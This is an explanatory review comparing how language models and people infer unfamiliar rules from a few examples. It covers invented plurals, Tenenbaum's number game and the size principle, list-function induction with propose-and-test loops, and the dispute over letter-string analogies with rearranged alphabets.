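# How well language models work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples, compared with people

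## What it means to work out a rule from a few examples

Rule induction means inferring a general rule from particular examples and applying it to new cases. A child who has heard "cats" and "cups" does this when forming the plural of an unfamiliar noun, and so does a linguist writing the first grammar of a language. Psychologists have studied the ability for decades. AI researchers now also use it to test language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text to predict how a text continues. They do so partly because a puzzle about an unfamiliar system should test reasoning more than recall. Whether a given puzzle does so depends on its design and on what the solver already knows.

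### Four nouns and two rules

Suppose a solver sees four nouns from an invented language, with their plurals:

| Singular | Meaning | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| mato | dog | matoko |
| belo | bird | beloko |
| suni | stone | suniki |
| keri | cup | keriki |

One rule that fits all four plurals is to add *k* and then repeat the word's last vowel. Another is to add *-ko* to the names of living things and *-ki* to the names of lifeless ones. When the solver then needs the plural of *tavi*, "goat", the vowel rule gives *taviki* and the living-things rule gives *taviko*, and the table doesn't show which is correct.

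A linguist would take either rule seriously, because both have counterparts in real languages. The Turkish suffix meaning "without" is *-siz*, *-suz*, *-süz* or *-sız*, depending on the last vowel of the word. Ojibwe, a language of the Great Lakes region, gives animate and inanimate nouns different plural endings.

A fifth example would help, up to a point. If the plural of *tavi* is *taviki*, the living-things rule is wrong. But another rule still fits all five nouns as well as the vowel rule does: words ending in *-o* take *-ko*, and all other words take *-ki*. The two rules differ on *lamu*, "river", where the vowel rule gives *lamuku* and the other gives *lamuki*. More examples would eliminate this alternative but leave others, including silly ones, such as the vowel rule with a single exception for a noun nobody has mentioned yet. Infinitely many rules agree on any finite list of examples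 and disagree elsewhere, so logic alone can't narrow them down to one.

So every solver needs a preference among rules before the examples arrive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the point exactly:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(examples | rule) × P(rule)

The last term is the solver's prior, or how plausible the solver finds the rule before seeing any examples. Given the four singulars, the vowel rule and the living-things rule each predict the four plurals with certainty, so the middle term is 1 for both. The examples therefore leave the ratio of the two rules' probabilities unchanged, and whatever the solver believes about the goat comes from the prior.

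Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias, and people and models may have different ones. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people and language models on a task about number concepts, using a Bayesian model as the framework. People moved flexibly between strict rules and looser judgements of similarity, while the language models relied more on mathematical rules. People also generalised from a single example where the language models needed more. A language model that disagrees with a person about a new case may therefore have started from a different prior rather than reasoned badly.

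Test designers can reduce this problem. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built *Hero's Journey*, a set of text games, around what they call an identifiability condition, which requires that the examples together be enough to recover the intended rule. In practice, that means varying one property while keeping another constant. The four nouns above fail the condition because every living thing ends in *o* and every lifeless thing in *i*. Adding a word for a goat that ends in *-i* would show which of the two properties matters. Even then, the examples are guaranteed to rule out only the rival rules that the designer thought of, so the learner must always prefer some rules over others.

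### Four routes to the same answer

If the vowel rule is correct and a solver writes *taviki*, the solver may have worked out the rule by comparing the pairs and then applied it to the word for goat.

A solver who already spoke the language could also answer from prior knowledge. Nobody speaks an invented language, but many tests use real ones. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LingOly-TOO* that OpenAI's GPT-5 can already translate Welsh, which makes a puzzle built on Welsh and English sentence pairs trivial for it. They also removed crucial information from puzzles so that reasoning alone could not solve them, but an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, still produced the correct Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales".

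Memorisation is narrower, because the solver recalls the answer from having seen the same puzzle or a near copy. Someone who had seen the answer sheet could do this without knowing anything else about the language.

Finally, the solver can copy, by noticing that *tavi* looks like *keri* and adding the same ending. Even without noticing the resemblance, it would be right half the time by picking an ending at random, because the table contains only two. More generally, if the examples contain *d* different answers, including the right one, a random choice among them succeeds with probability 1/*d*. Zheng and colleagues calculated this chance level for their games and found one task on which the success of two models rose and fell with it, rather than with the amount of information the examples gave about the rule.

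There is no sharp line between copying and inducing a rule. "Use the ending of the most similar word" is itself a kind of rule, and it works fairly well for these nouns. The difference appears with *lamu*. No noun in the table ends in *u*, so copying can only produce *lamuko* or *lamuki*.

All four routes earn the same point for *taviki*, and a score of 70% over a hundred such items could be almost any mixture of them. To separate the routes, an experimenter has to change the task and see which successes survive. In idealised form:

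| Route | Examples removed | Language respelled | Puzzle newly written | Answer needs an ending not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inducing the rule | fails | works | works | works |
| Prior knowledge | works | fails | works | works |
| Memorisation | works | fails | fails | works |
| Copying | fails | works | works | fails |

The table is a simplification, since a real solver can partly know a language and induce the rest. Another check is to ask solvers to state the rule. When Zheng and colleagues did this, some models that could not state the rule still finished the games more efficiently than people who had missed it. Copying would explain that. But failing to state a rule is weak evidence by itself, because people can follow rules they can't explain. English speakers pronounce the endings of "cats" and "dogs" differently, and few could say why.

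### What is in the weights and what is in the prompt

A language model has two sources of information to use on the four nouns. The first is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. They hold whatever the model has retained about Turkish suffixes or about goats being alive. The second is the prompt, the text the model receives with the request. If the language is truly new, the four pairs appear only in the prompt.

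To continue the line after *tavi*, the model uses both sources to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its use of the examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. The word "learning" can be misleading, because the weights do not change. If the same model gets the question about the goat in a new conversation without the table, it no longer has the plurals to work from. In terms of Bayes' rule, the weights correspond roughly to the prior, and the prompt supplies the examples. This is only an analogy, and a model can behave somewhat like the formula without doing any such calculation.

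A model that answers at once must work out the ending from the table in the limited computation that comes before each piece of output. Developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps first. It can use the lines it has already written to compute the next, so it can write down a guess and return to it. For the four nouns, it might propose "add *-ko*", find that this fails on *suni*, and then try "*-ko* for animals", which fits all four. A careful solver would keep looking and find that the vowel rule fits too. One that stops at the first rule that fits will answer *taviko* without finding the other rule. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) similarly describe recent systems as exploring alternative paths, verifying solutions and revising answers.

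The extra writing a model does before answering improves its score. On linguistics puzzles in altered spelling, Khouja and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, scored 0.44 with its thinking mode on and 0.30 with it off. OpenAI's o3-mini, from the same period, scored 0.31 at its high reasoning setting and 0.13 at its low one. Because each comparison is within a single model, differences in stored knowledge cannot explain the gaps. When the researchers read a sample of Claude's written reasoning, they found some passages in which it reached the right suffixes by sensible steps, but many more failures, including analyses that it repeated with different conclusions.

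### Contamination and coverage

Contamination and training coverage are easily confused. Contamination is the presence of the test items or their answers in a model's training data, such as a web page listing the plural of *tavi*. Training coverage is how densely the data contains rules, languages or tasks like the one in the test. A shelf of Turkish grammars would count as coverage because, although it contains no word of the invented language, it might well lead a model to favour the vowel rule.

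Only contamination has a simple fix, which is to write new puzzles and keep them secret until the test. Sánchez and colleagues did this with the problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, so no model could have been trained on them. Models may still have been trained on text in or about the languages, since all five have short articles in the English Wikipedia, and large public collections of web text contain small amounts of material labelled as being in two of them.

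Khouja and colleagues obtained five problems from the 2025 UK Linguistics Olympiad before anyone had published them online and gave them to several models, in the original spelling and in an altered one. Scores dropped with the altered spelling by about as much as they had on older, published problems. Familiarity with the languages can explain the drop on these unpublished problems, but recall of published answers cannot. Five problems is a small sample, but a second finding also supports the familiarity explanation. At the two hardest levels of the main test, the drop was larger for languages with more speakers, which presumably take up more of the training data.

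People benefit from coverage too. A Spanish speaker has a head start on a puzzle about Portuguese, and olympiad contestants prepare mostly by solving past problems. Every solver needs a prior, so experience of similar rules will matter. Contamination spoils a test of induction, but coverage is better treated as a quantity to measure. The harder question is how little coverage a solver can have and still find the rule.

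### What a fair comparison has to state

"Human performance" is hard to interpret without knowing who was tested. Khouja and colleagues tested 172 people on six puzzles, which the researchers chose as relatively easy to give novices a realistic chance. The 2026 olympiad had 255 contestants, most of whom had come through a national contest. A model could comfortably beat the first group and lose to the second. The number of people tested also matters. Zheng and colleagues had seven participants and call their human baseline indicative.

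How individual results are combined can shift the standard just as much. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) recommends that researchers report how many people answered each item, what training and guidelines they had, and whether the overall figure is an average or a majority vote. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test made of tasks that people should find easy, shows why this matters. Four people tried each of 315 candidate tasks. The average person was right 80.3% of the time, but all four were right on only 50.5% of the tasks. The designers then dropped every task that fewer than three people had solved and trimmed the set further, to 136 tasks, on which the average person scored 90.8%. The human level is therefore about 50%, 80% or 91%, depending on the definition.

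Attempts need to be counted because a solver can find the right answer by trying every option. If the only choices for the goat are *-ko* and *-ki*, a solver with two tries is certain to get it right. Zheng and colleagues therefore give full marks for efficiency only if the solver succeeds on the first attempt, and none if it needs as many attempts as it would take to try every option.

Results also depend on time and equipment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires reports to state, at minimum, how much time and what resources people had. It also recommends strong incentives, since a bored or badly equipped group produces a baseline that is too low. For *Humanity's First Exam*, people worked with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, without calculators, code or web search, to match the conditions for the models. Olympiad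 contestants have six hours for five problems. A model's equipment includes its harness, the software that controls what it sees, remembers and can do during a test. The harness can change scores greatly. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one model's best score is 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

Finally, scores depend on how answers are marked. Exact match gives credit only when an answer is identical to the reference, so a solver who finds the rule but gets one letter wrong receives nothing. Partial credit can be too generous to a solver who gets the rule wrong. One puzzle that Khouja and colleagues used asks for "your iguana", with a plural "your", in Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua. The puzzle supplies *kahma*, "iguana", and the answer is *kahmanama*, with *-mana-* inside the noun. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote *kahmana*, which has most of the right letters but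 the wrong grammar. A measure based on shared letters would reward the model largely for copying the noun. Human markers who also read the solver's explanation, as the olympiad's jury does, can give credit for the rule separately.

In late 2026, the best proprietary models match strong human solvers on some demanding tests. The olympiad's jury gave Claude Opus 4.8 a gold-medal score. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. Frontier models had scored 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, according to ARC Prize (2026). Open models did much worse at the olympiad. In the text games that Zheng and colleagues published in June, people outperformed every model tested, but the tested models included smaller ones such as GPT-5.4-mini and none of the year's strongest.

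## Number concepts and list rules: what people and models infer from one to four examples

### The number game

The number game is one of the simplest tests of rule induction. A hidden rule picks out some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few numbers that fit the rule, but none that don't, and judges which others fit. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), Tenenbaum gave the game to eight people, who rated the probability that each of 30 test numbers fit the rule.

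After seeing the number 16, people gave most test numbers fairly similar ratings. They rated 8 above 9 and 6, and 17 above 87, so both arithmetic and closeness to 16 affected their judgement. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave ratings near 1 to powers of two and near 0 to everything else. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, they gave lower ratings to numbers further from the examples. These ratings fell below one half about two or three numbers beyond the highest or lowest example.

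After seeing four numbers, people overwhelmingly settled on the same rule, even though the numbers also fit "even numbers" and "powers of two except 32". Tenenbaum explains this by how many numbers each candidate rule allows.

### The size principle

Call a candidate set of numbers a hypothesis, *h*, and write |*h*| for the number of its members. As before, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by P(*X* | *h*), the probability of the examples *X* if that hypothesis is true, and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. With the invented plurals, P(*X* | *h*) didn't help to choose between the rules. In the number game it helps a great deal, provided the learner assumes that the examples are random draws from the hidden set. A set with |*h*| members then produces any particular member with probability 1/|*h*|, and for *n* independent draws

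P(*X* | *h*) = 1/|*h*|ⁿ

if every example belongs to *h*, and 0 otherwise. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Small sets that fit gain on large sets that fit, and the gain compounds with every example.

| Hypothesis | Members | Likelihood of 16 | Likelihood of 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 6 | 1/6 | 1/1,296 |
| Powers of four | 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Numbers from 12 to 20 | 9 | 1/9 | 0 |
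| Even numbers | 50 | 1/50 | 1/6,250,000 |

A single 16 favours powers of two over even numbers by 1/6 to 1/50, or about 8 to 1. With all four examples, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. Four random draws from the even numbers would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries. One example can also favour unusual rules. The 16 alone favours "powers of four" over "powers of two", but the 8 rules out "powers of four".

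In Tenenbaum's model, the probability that a new number belongs to the concept is the total probability of all the hypotheses that contain it, so the learner doesn't have to choose one hypothesis. Judgements are all-or-nothing when one hypothesis has nearly all the probability and graded when many share it.

The effect of closeness comes from the prior. Tenenbaum's list has 5,083 hypotheses: 33 mathematical properties, such as "prime" or "ends in 6", and all 5,050 unbroken intervals, such as "from 12 to 20". Half of the prior probability goes to the properties and half to the intervals, with more given to intervals about ten numbers long. The average interval therefore starts with about 1/150 of the probability of a property. But a great many intervals contain 16, and after 16 appears they together have somewhat more than a quarter of the probability, which is enough to make 17 more likely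 than 87 to fit the rule. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the intervals have little effect, because any interval containing all four numbers has at least 63 members, and its likelihood is less than 1/12,000 of that for powers of two. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, only intervals remain, because no property on the list fits.

This model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and one that kept the principle but always chose the smallest set that fits accounted for 47%. Choosing the smallest set works badly for a single example. The smallest set containing 16 contains only 16, so this version never generalises from one number.

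### What o1-mini did with one number

Bazigaran and Sohn tested OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, on the game. Their human data came from a public 2016 dataset with 255 sets of one to four examples, in which at least nine people had answered yes or no for each target number. They gave the model short instructions and asked for a direct yes or no on every target from 1 to 100. They did this ten times for each set, for a total of 255,000 questions.

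Given only 15, 10 or 43, o1-mini accepted almost no number except the one it had seen. People accepted both nearby numbers and numbers that shared a property with the example, such as being a multiple of five. Given 10 and 3, people were less likely to accept a number the farther it was from the examples, but o1-mini showed little of this pattern. Given 70 and 15, both people and o1-mini found a rule that fit the two numbers. Once there were three examples, both relied mostly on rules.

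To find the source of the difference, Bazigaran and Sohn fitted Tenenbaum's model and three altered versions of it to both sets of answers. They measured misfit with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Misfit to people | Misfit to o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, half the prior on rules | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Best-fitting prior and noise level | 0.30 | 0.49 |
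| Most probable hypothesis only, no averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Smallest set that fits, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

People and o1-mini differ only slightly in their preference for rules: the best fit puts 0.9 of the prior on rules for people and all of it for o1-mini. They differ more in how they choose among the sets that fit the examples. Of the versions of the model, the one that picks the smallest fitting set describes o1-mini best and people worst. Its advantage for o1-mini is especially large when there is only one example, which explains o1-mini's behaviour with a lone 15 or 43. With four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close to the baseline model as people's were.

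The procedure may exaggerate the contrast, because the human figures average over people with different hunches and can look graded even if every individual is certain. Ten answers from one model lack that variety. This can hardly be the whole explanation, though, because Tenenbaum's participants rated each number on a scale and all produced much the same gradients.

Bazigaran and Sohn also tried GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B, all from 2024, and found less systematic behaviour. DeepSeek-V3 mostly stuck to the examples. Llama-3-8B, at its most deterministic setting, often accepted nearly every number. Bazigaran and Sohn left newer models to future work, so the finding that models need more examples than people covers only models from 2024.

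### A different bias is not always a worse one

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, found that GPT-4's judgements in the number game were clearly different from people's. Ellis pointed out that this did not make them wrong, since there is no correct answer to whether, for example, 30 belongs to the same concept as 60.

Suppose the correct set is the powers of two and the player sees 16. A player who accepts only 16 judges 95 of the 100 numbers correctly, and one who also accepts 15 and 17 judges 93 correctly. By this measure, o1-mini's caution looks sensible. But the cautious player has found none of the five other members, and a child who thought "dog" meant only the family's own dog would have learned very little. Whether refusing to generalise is a weakness depends on how much it matters to miss members of the set.

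The preference for rules is easier to defend. The 255 example sets come from 79 concepts that the dataset's makers built by applying functions such as 2ⁿ + 1 to families such as squares and primes. For concepts like these, a learner who relies only on rules has a better prior than people who judge by how close the numbers are.

The order of examples can also change the rule people infer. This is an error under Bayes' rule, which multiplies the likelihoods of the examples together, so their order shouldn't matter. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) models an earlier experiment in which people saw the same seven numbers in two orders. When 31 came second, straight after 30, people inferred something like "numbers around 30" and kept to it even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. When 31 came sixth, they settled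 on multiples of three and ignored 31. The researchers reproduced the effect with a small pool of hypotheses that GPT-4 proposes and revises as each number arrives. They also modelled Zendo, a game in which players discover a hidden rule by building arrangements of coloured shapes. There, extra computation eventually made their model a worse match to people, so how closely a model resembles people and how well it reasons need to be measured separately.

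Comparing strength requires a task with right answers. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used one in which the learner sees small groups of shapes and labels the ones that are "wudsy", a made-up word. The correct labels follow each group. There are 112 rules, ranging from "blue" to "same shape as a yellow object", with about 75 objects and 22 people for each. The models read descriptions of the shapes. On the last quarter of the objects, when the learner has had the most evidence, the scores were:

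| Learner | All rules | Rules using only "and", "or" and "not" | Rules comparing objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.5% | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81.3% | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 84.0% | 96.9% | 78.4% |

These gaps are small, but the scale is compressed, since even GPT-2, a model from 2019, got 71% on a shorter version. Ellis had reported that GPT-4 performed well below people on the same material. Loo and colleagues suggest that a different prompt or an update to GPT-4 may explain why the two studies differ.

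When asked to state its rules, GPT-4 gave a final statement equivalent to the true rule for 44% of the simpler rules and for none of the rules that compare objects. For "circle or blue" it gave "blue or (yellow or green circle)", which is correct but clumsy. Its labels agreed with its stated rules about 96% of the time, so the statements seem connected to how it labelled the shapes. GPT-4 came close to human accuracy here with rules that were often wrong but labelled most of the objects correctly. There is no matching figure for people, whose descriptions were generally vaguer than the rules they seemed to be using.

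People and language models share some biases, and both find simpler concepts easier to learn. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) found that language models' success on concept-learning tasks closely tracked the logical complexity of the concept.

### Rules that turn one list into another

With yes-or-no answers, a learner can score well on a half-right rule. List functions make that much harder, because the learner must produce a whole list. The hidden rule is a small program that turns one list of numbers into another. If 1 3 9 7 becomes 1 1 3 3 9 9 7 7, most people see at once that the program repeats every number. Others are harder:

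| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 7 9 0 2 6 8 3 4 6 | 0 9 7 4 6 3 |
| 1 7 8 2 5 6 1 | 8 7 1 4 5 1 |
| 6 7 1 3 2 0 8 9 4 5 | 1 7 6 4 2 8 |

In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024), one program outputs the third, second and first numbers of a list, then always a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. About half of the participants never worked it out, and the others usually needed three to five examples.

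Participants did ten rounds of eleven trials online. In each trial they saw an input, typed the output they expected, and then saw the correct output. They had no examples for the first trial of a round, and a single typo made an answer wrong. On the 100 functions the researchers analysed, people gave the right list 52.1% of the time, with averages for individual functions ranging from 4.2% to 86.8%.

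For the learning curves, Rule and colleagues counted a function as learned only after a person's last mistake on it. Half of the functions had been learned by at least one person after one trial, three quarters after two, and 99% within eight. Within eight trials, 54% of the functions had been learned by at least half of the people, and only 2% by everyone.

The 389 people behind these figures were paid online workers. Few were programmers, and programming experience made little difference. Those with none averaged 49%, and those with substantial experience averaged 53%. The researchers had dropped 106 of the original 498 for signs of low effort, such as finishing too fast or giving very few correct answers, which could have raised the human average. But in a replication with better-paid volunteers, they dropped only one person and the average was higher.

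The only large language model in that study was OpenAI's Codex, an early model trained on program code. It learned about as many functions as a person at the 25th percentile. Its score stayed about the same with newly generated examples, so memorisation of the published examples was probably not helping.

### Propose, test and revise

Codex wrote one program per trial and had no chance to correct it. In 2023 researchers began letting models revise their programs. The model proposes several rules in ordinary language and translates each into code. Software then runs the code on the examples and returns any failures to the model, which revises the code. The test exposes rules that sound plausible but don't fit the examples. Some agents that play ARC-AGI-3 use a similar process to write a game's rules as code.

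In an early system by Ellis (2023), Codex proposed number concepts in English and translated them into Python, and a Bayesian formula weighted the ones that fitted the examples. With 50 to 100 proposals and a prior tuned on human answers, the system matched people's ratings very closely, whereas Tenenbaum's model had needed more than 5,000 hypotheses. *Hypothesis Search* (2023) applied the approach to list functions and three other sets of puzzles. Removing either the English stage or the code stage tended to make the results worse.

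Two years later, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison with people in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*. They ran the loop with GPT-4o on the same 100 functions and eleven trials that Rule and colleagues had used. GPT-4o proposed 64 rules per trial and condensed them to eight. It then wrote eight programs for each and revised failing ones up to three times. The average scores were 52.1% for people, 48.7% for the loop, 35.9% for GPT-4o writing a program directly and 32.2% for Codex. The loop thus closed most of the gap between GPT-4o writing a program directly and people, but by the researchers' count it used up to 257 calls to the model per trial.

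The loop's weak point was proposing rules. Another language model judged at least one of the 64 proposed rules correct in only 46% of trials, and the condensing step left no correct rule in about a quarter of those. When a correct rule survived, the final program nearly always worked. Revision was good at fixing code, but when the rule itself was wrong, it produced a program that fitted all the examples only 4.3% of the time.

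Parab and colleagues also report that 45.4% of the programs that passed the test had the wrong rule. Each trial tests only one new list, so a program with the wrong rule can pass. This weakens the claim that the loop matches people, though people may also have got some lists right for the wrong reasons, and nobody checked their rules in the same way.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Patterns Over Principles*. They gave models ten examples of each of 250 list functions and counted a function as solved only if the model's program got ten further lists right. Without any written reasoning, GPT-4o solved 39.9% and DeepSeek-V3 43.1%. When three of the ten examples contained errors, the scores fell to 26.1% and 30.5%, even though the prompt warned of noise.

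A more recent study of list functions, *Heuristic Classification of Thoughts Prompting (HCoT)* (2026), still used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. All three date from January 2025 or earlier, so the list-function scores, like those from the number game, don't show what the frontier models of late 2026 can do. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) includes newer reasoning models and has models generate hypotheses about hierarchies of concepts. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4 consistently beat the older Llama-3-70B, but every model scored lower on the stricter of two accuracy measures, and scores on that measure fell faster as the hierarchies grew taller.

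*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) shows how a model approached a list puzzle before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The list 4 34 17 7 5 becomes 17 7 5, and 88 8 55 12 4 2 75 becomes 55 12 75. The rule is to keep only the numbers that lie between the first two in value. Before the training, the model tried "remove every number larger than the one before it". It overlooked the leading 4 and wrongly decided that this rule fit the first example, then saw that it failed on the second. It went on to try about fifteen more rules without checking any of them against all the examples. After the training, it systematically ruled out candidates that failed on earlier examples.

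Piriyakulkij and colleagues used the loop instead to model how people learn. Their system, which took only five proposals at a time from GPT-4, was far better than a symbolic search through 500,000 programs at predicting which of the 250 list functions people find hard. They deliberately left out reasoning models. They believe that training a model to produce one best answer works against considering many plausible rules, and that ordinary pretraining is closer to how people learn by association.

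All these learners take the examples they are given. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, let the learner ask for its own. A language model supplies candidate programs and their prior probabilities, and the algorithm requests the output for whichever input it expects to be most informative about the candidates. It stops when one group of equivalent programs holds more than half of the probability. If the target's group starts with probability *p*, at most one half, and every answer carries at least γ bits of information, the number of questions is at most

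⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2*p*))⌋ + 1

If each answer provides one bit of information, the method needs at most nine questions to find a program with a prior probability of one in a thousand, and at most nineteen for one in a million. On CodeARC, which tests whether a learner can recover Python functions by querying them, the method improved accuracy for most of the language models tried, by up to 22 percentage points over the model working alone. It still returns the wrong program when another program with a higher prior probability fits every answer. Chan and Cotterell found that poorly calibrated probabilities from the language model limited the method's accuracy.

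## Letter-string analogies with a rearranged alphabet

### One example and a new string

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one example of a change to a string of letters and applies the same change to a new string. If "i j k" becomes "i j l", what does "r s t" become? Most people answer "r s u", because they take the change to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s as a small, idealised setting for studying how people make analogies.

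As with the invented plurals, other rules also fit the example. "Replace the last letter with *l*" gives "r s l", and "change every *k* to *l*" leaves "r s t" unchanged. Researchers mark "r s u" as correct because people generally agree on it.

Now suppose that *u* and *b* change places. The solver sees the whole new alphabet, which begins "a u c d" and ends "s t b v w x y z". The letter after *t* is now *b*, so the answer is "r s b". The rule is the same, and a solver who knows it only needs to look up one letter. If a solver still answers "r s u", exact match can't show whether the solver found the rule but applied it to the ordinary alphabet, or continued a familiar sequence without any rule.

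Researchers call this kind of variant a counterfactual task. They keep the rule, change something that appears very often in models' training data, and see whether the score falls. Khouja and colleagues' respelled language puzzles use the same idea. A lower score suggests that the solver relies on familiar material, but only if the solver understands the changed set-up and the change doesn't make the task harder in some other way. The long dispute over letter strings is mostly about whether the change adds such difficulty.

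### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The study used new problems built around six changes: extending a sequence, moving the last letter one place forward in the alphabet, moving the first letter one place back, deleting a repeated letter, replacing an out-of-place letter, and sorting. Harder problems added complications, such as reversing the new string or doubling each of its letters.

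GPT-3 did better than the students overall. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs, so if the students got half the problems right, GPT-3 would get 64% right. Most of the advantage came from the simplest problems. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same types of problem. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without direct training, though they noted that its scores dropped when they phrased the problems as full sentences.

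Hodel and West (2023) objected in *Response* that many web pages discuss letter-string puzzles, so GPT-3 might have learned from similar ones. They shuffled the whole alphabet into an order beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a and made each step two letters long. If "x y l k" becomes "x y l b", the last letter has moved two places along the new order, so "t n j r" should become "t n j a". Accuracy stayed high among 121 University of Washington students. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of change. It did well on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting, which never require a letter that isn't already in the string.

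Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic version. They made 28 alphabets with between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and others that consisted of symbols. Each of 263 online participants solved 14 problems. The scores below are averages over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one:

| Added complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
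|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell as the alphabets became stranger and fell furthest with symbols. On the hardest problems, both people and models did badly with every alphabet, so those results are weak evidence about robustness.

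People also beat all three models on the simplest problems with the ordinary alphabet, which reverses the original result. When Lewis and Mitchell repeated the original test, GPT-3's scores were close to the earlier ones, so the reversal came from their participants, who did better than the Los Angeles students had.

The models mostly understood the altered alphabets. GPT-4 was always right when Lewis and Mitchell asked it which letter came next in one of them, and right at least 97% of the time when they asked which letter came before. Some of its wrong answers to the analogies still used the ordinary alphabet. Other wrong answers, like "r s l" above, followed a different rule that also fit the example. These made up 39% of a sample of people's errors, 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's, so people found a valid rule more often than their scores suggest.

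### Does an altered alphabet test counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet adds a separate difficulty. A solver has to work out the positions of two letters in the list to see how far apart they are, and language models were known to be bad at counting. Webb and colleagues used problems with Hodel and West's alphabet to test a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

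In one problem, "q a h v" becomes "q a h m". GPT-4 wrote code that looked up each letter's position, counting from zero, and got 12, 13, 14, 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14, 17 for the second. It inferred that the last letter moves forward two places and correctly changed "k w b f" to "k w b t".

With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems with one-letter steps and 30 of 60 with two-letter steps. It did about as well as two groups of 99 and 97 online participants, but significantly worse than they did when it worked without code. GPT-4 with code got nearly the same results on a newly made alphabet, so it was probably not recalling Hodel and West's published problems.

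The comparison has a flaw, though. When GPT-4 couldn't run code, Webb and colleagues told it to give only the answer. When it could, it was free to reason at length first, and it usually did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the written reasoning rather than from counting. More direct evidence for the role of counting comes from a group of ten problems in which GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a two-letter step. In nine of them, it didn't use code to measure the step, assumed it was one letter, and got the answer wrong. In the tenth, it measured the step and got the answer right.

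Lewis and Mitchell disagreed that the problems require knowing letters' positions. A solver can see which letter follows *b* without knowing that *b* is the sixth letter of an alphabet. This seems right for one-letter steps, and GPT-4 passed the checks that asked for such a lookup. But to solve an analogy, it had to make several lookups, compare the results and apply the change before writing anything. A model could fail to combine these steps even if it could do each one separately.

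The results of another of their tests are harder to explain by counting, because the problems have no alphabet to count through. In a digit matrix, the solver fills a gap in a three-by-three grid of digits that follows a pattern. GPT-4 scored 81.0% when the gap was in the bottom right corner, as in the original problems, but 47.7% when it could be anywhere, even though GPT-4 could say where the gap was. People scored 71.5% and 77.1% respectively. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's score. What GPT-4 had learned carried over to unfamiliar symbols but much less well to an unfamiliar layout, which fits neither pure recall nor a fully general ability to work out rules.

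Both sides have drawn conclusions that are too broad. The University of Amsterdam's press release *Why GPT can't think like humans* (2025) quotes Lewis and Mitchell as concluding that GPT models "often rely on superficial patterns rather than deep comprehension". But the models could hardly have scored 35% to 49% by recalling stored answers, because most of the problems used newly made alphabets. The code experiment shows that GPT-4 could find many of the rules when it didn't have to answer immediately, but not that GPT-3 had been doing so in 2022. Together, the results suggest that these early models often found the rule but were much worse than people at applying it to unfamiliar material when they had to answer at once.

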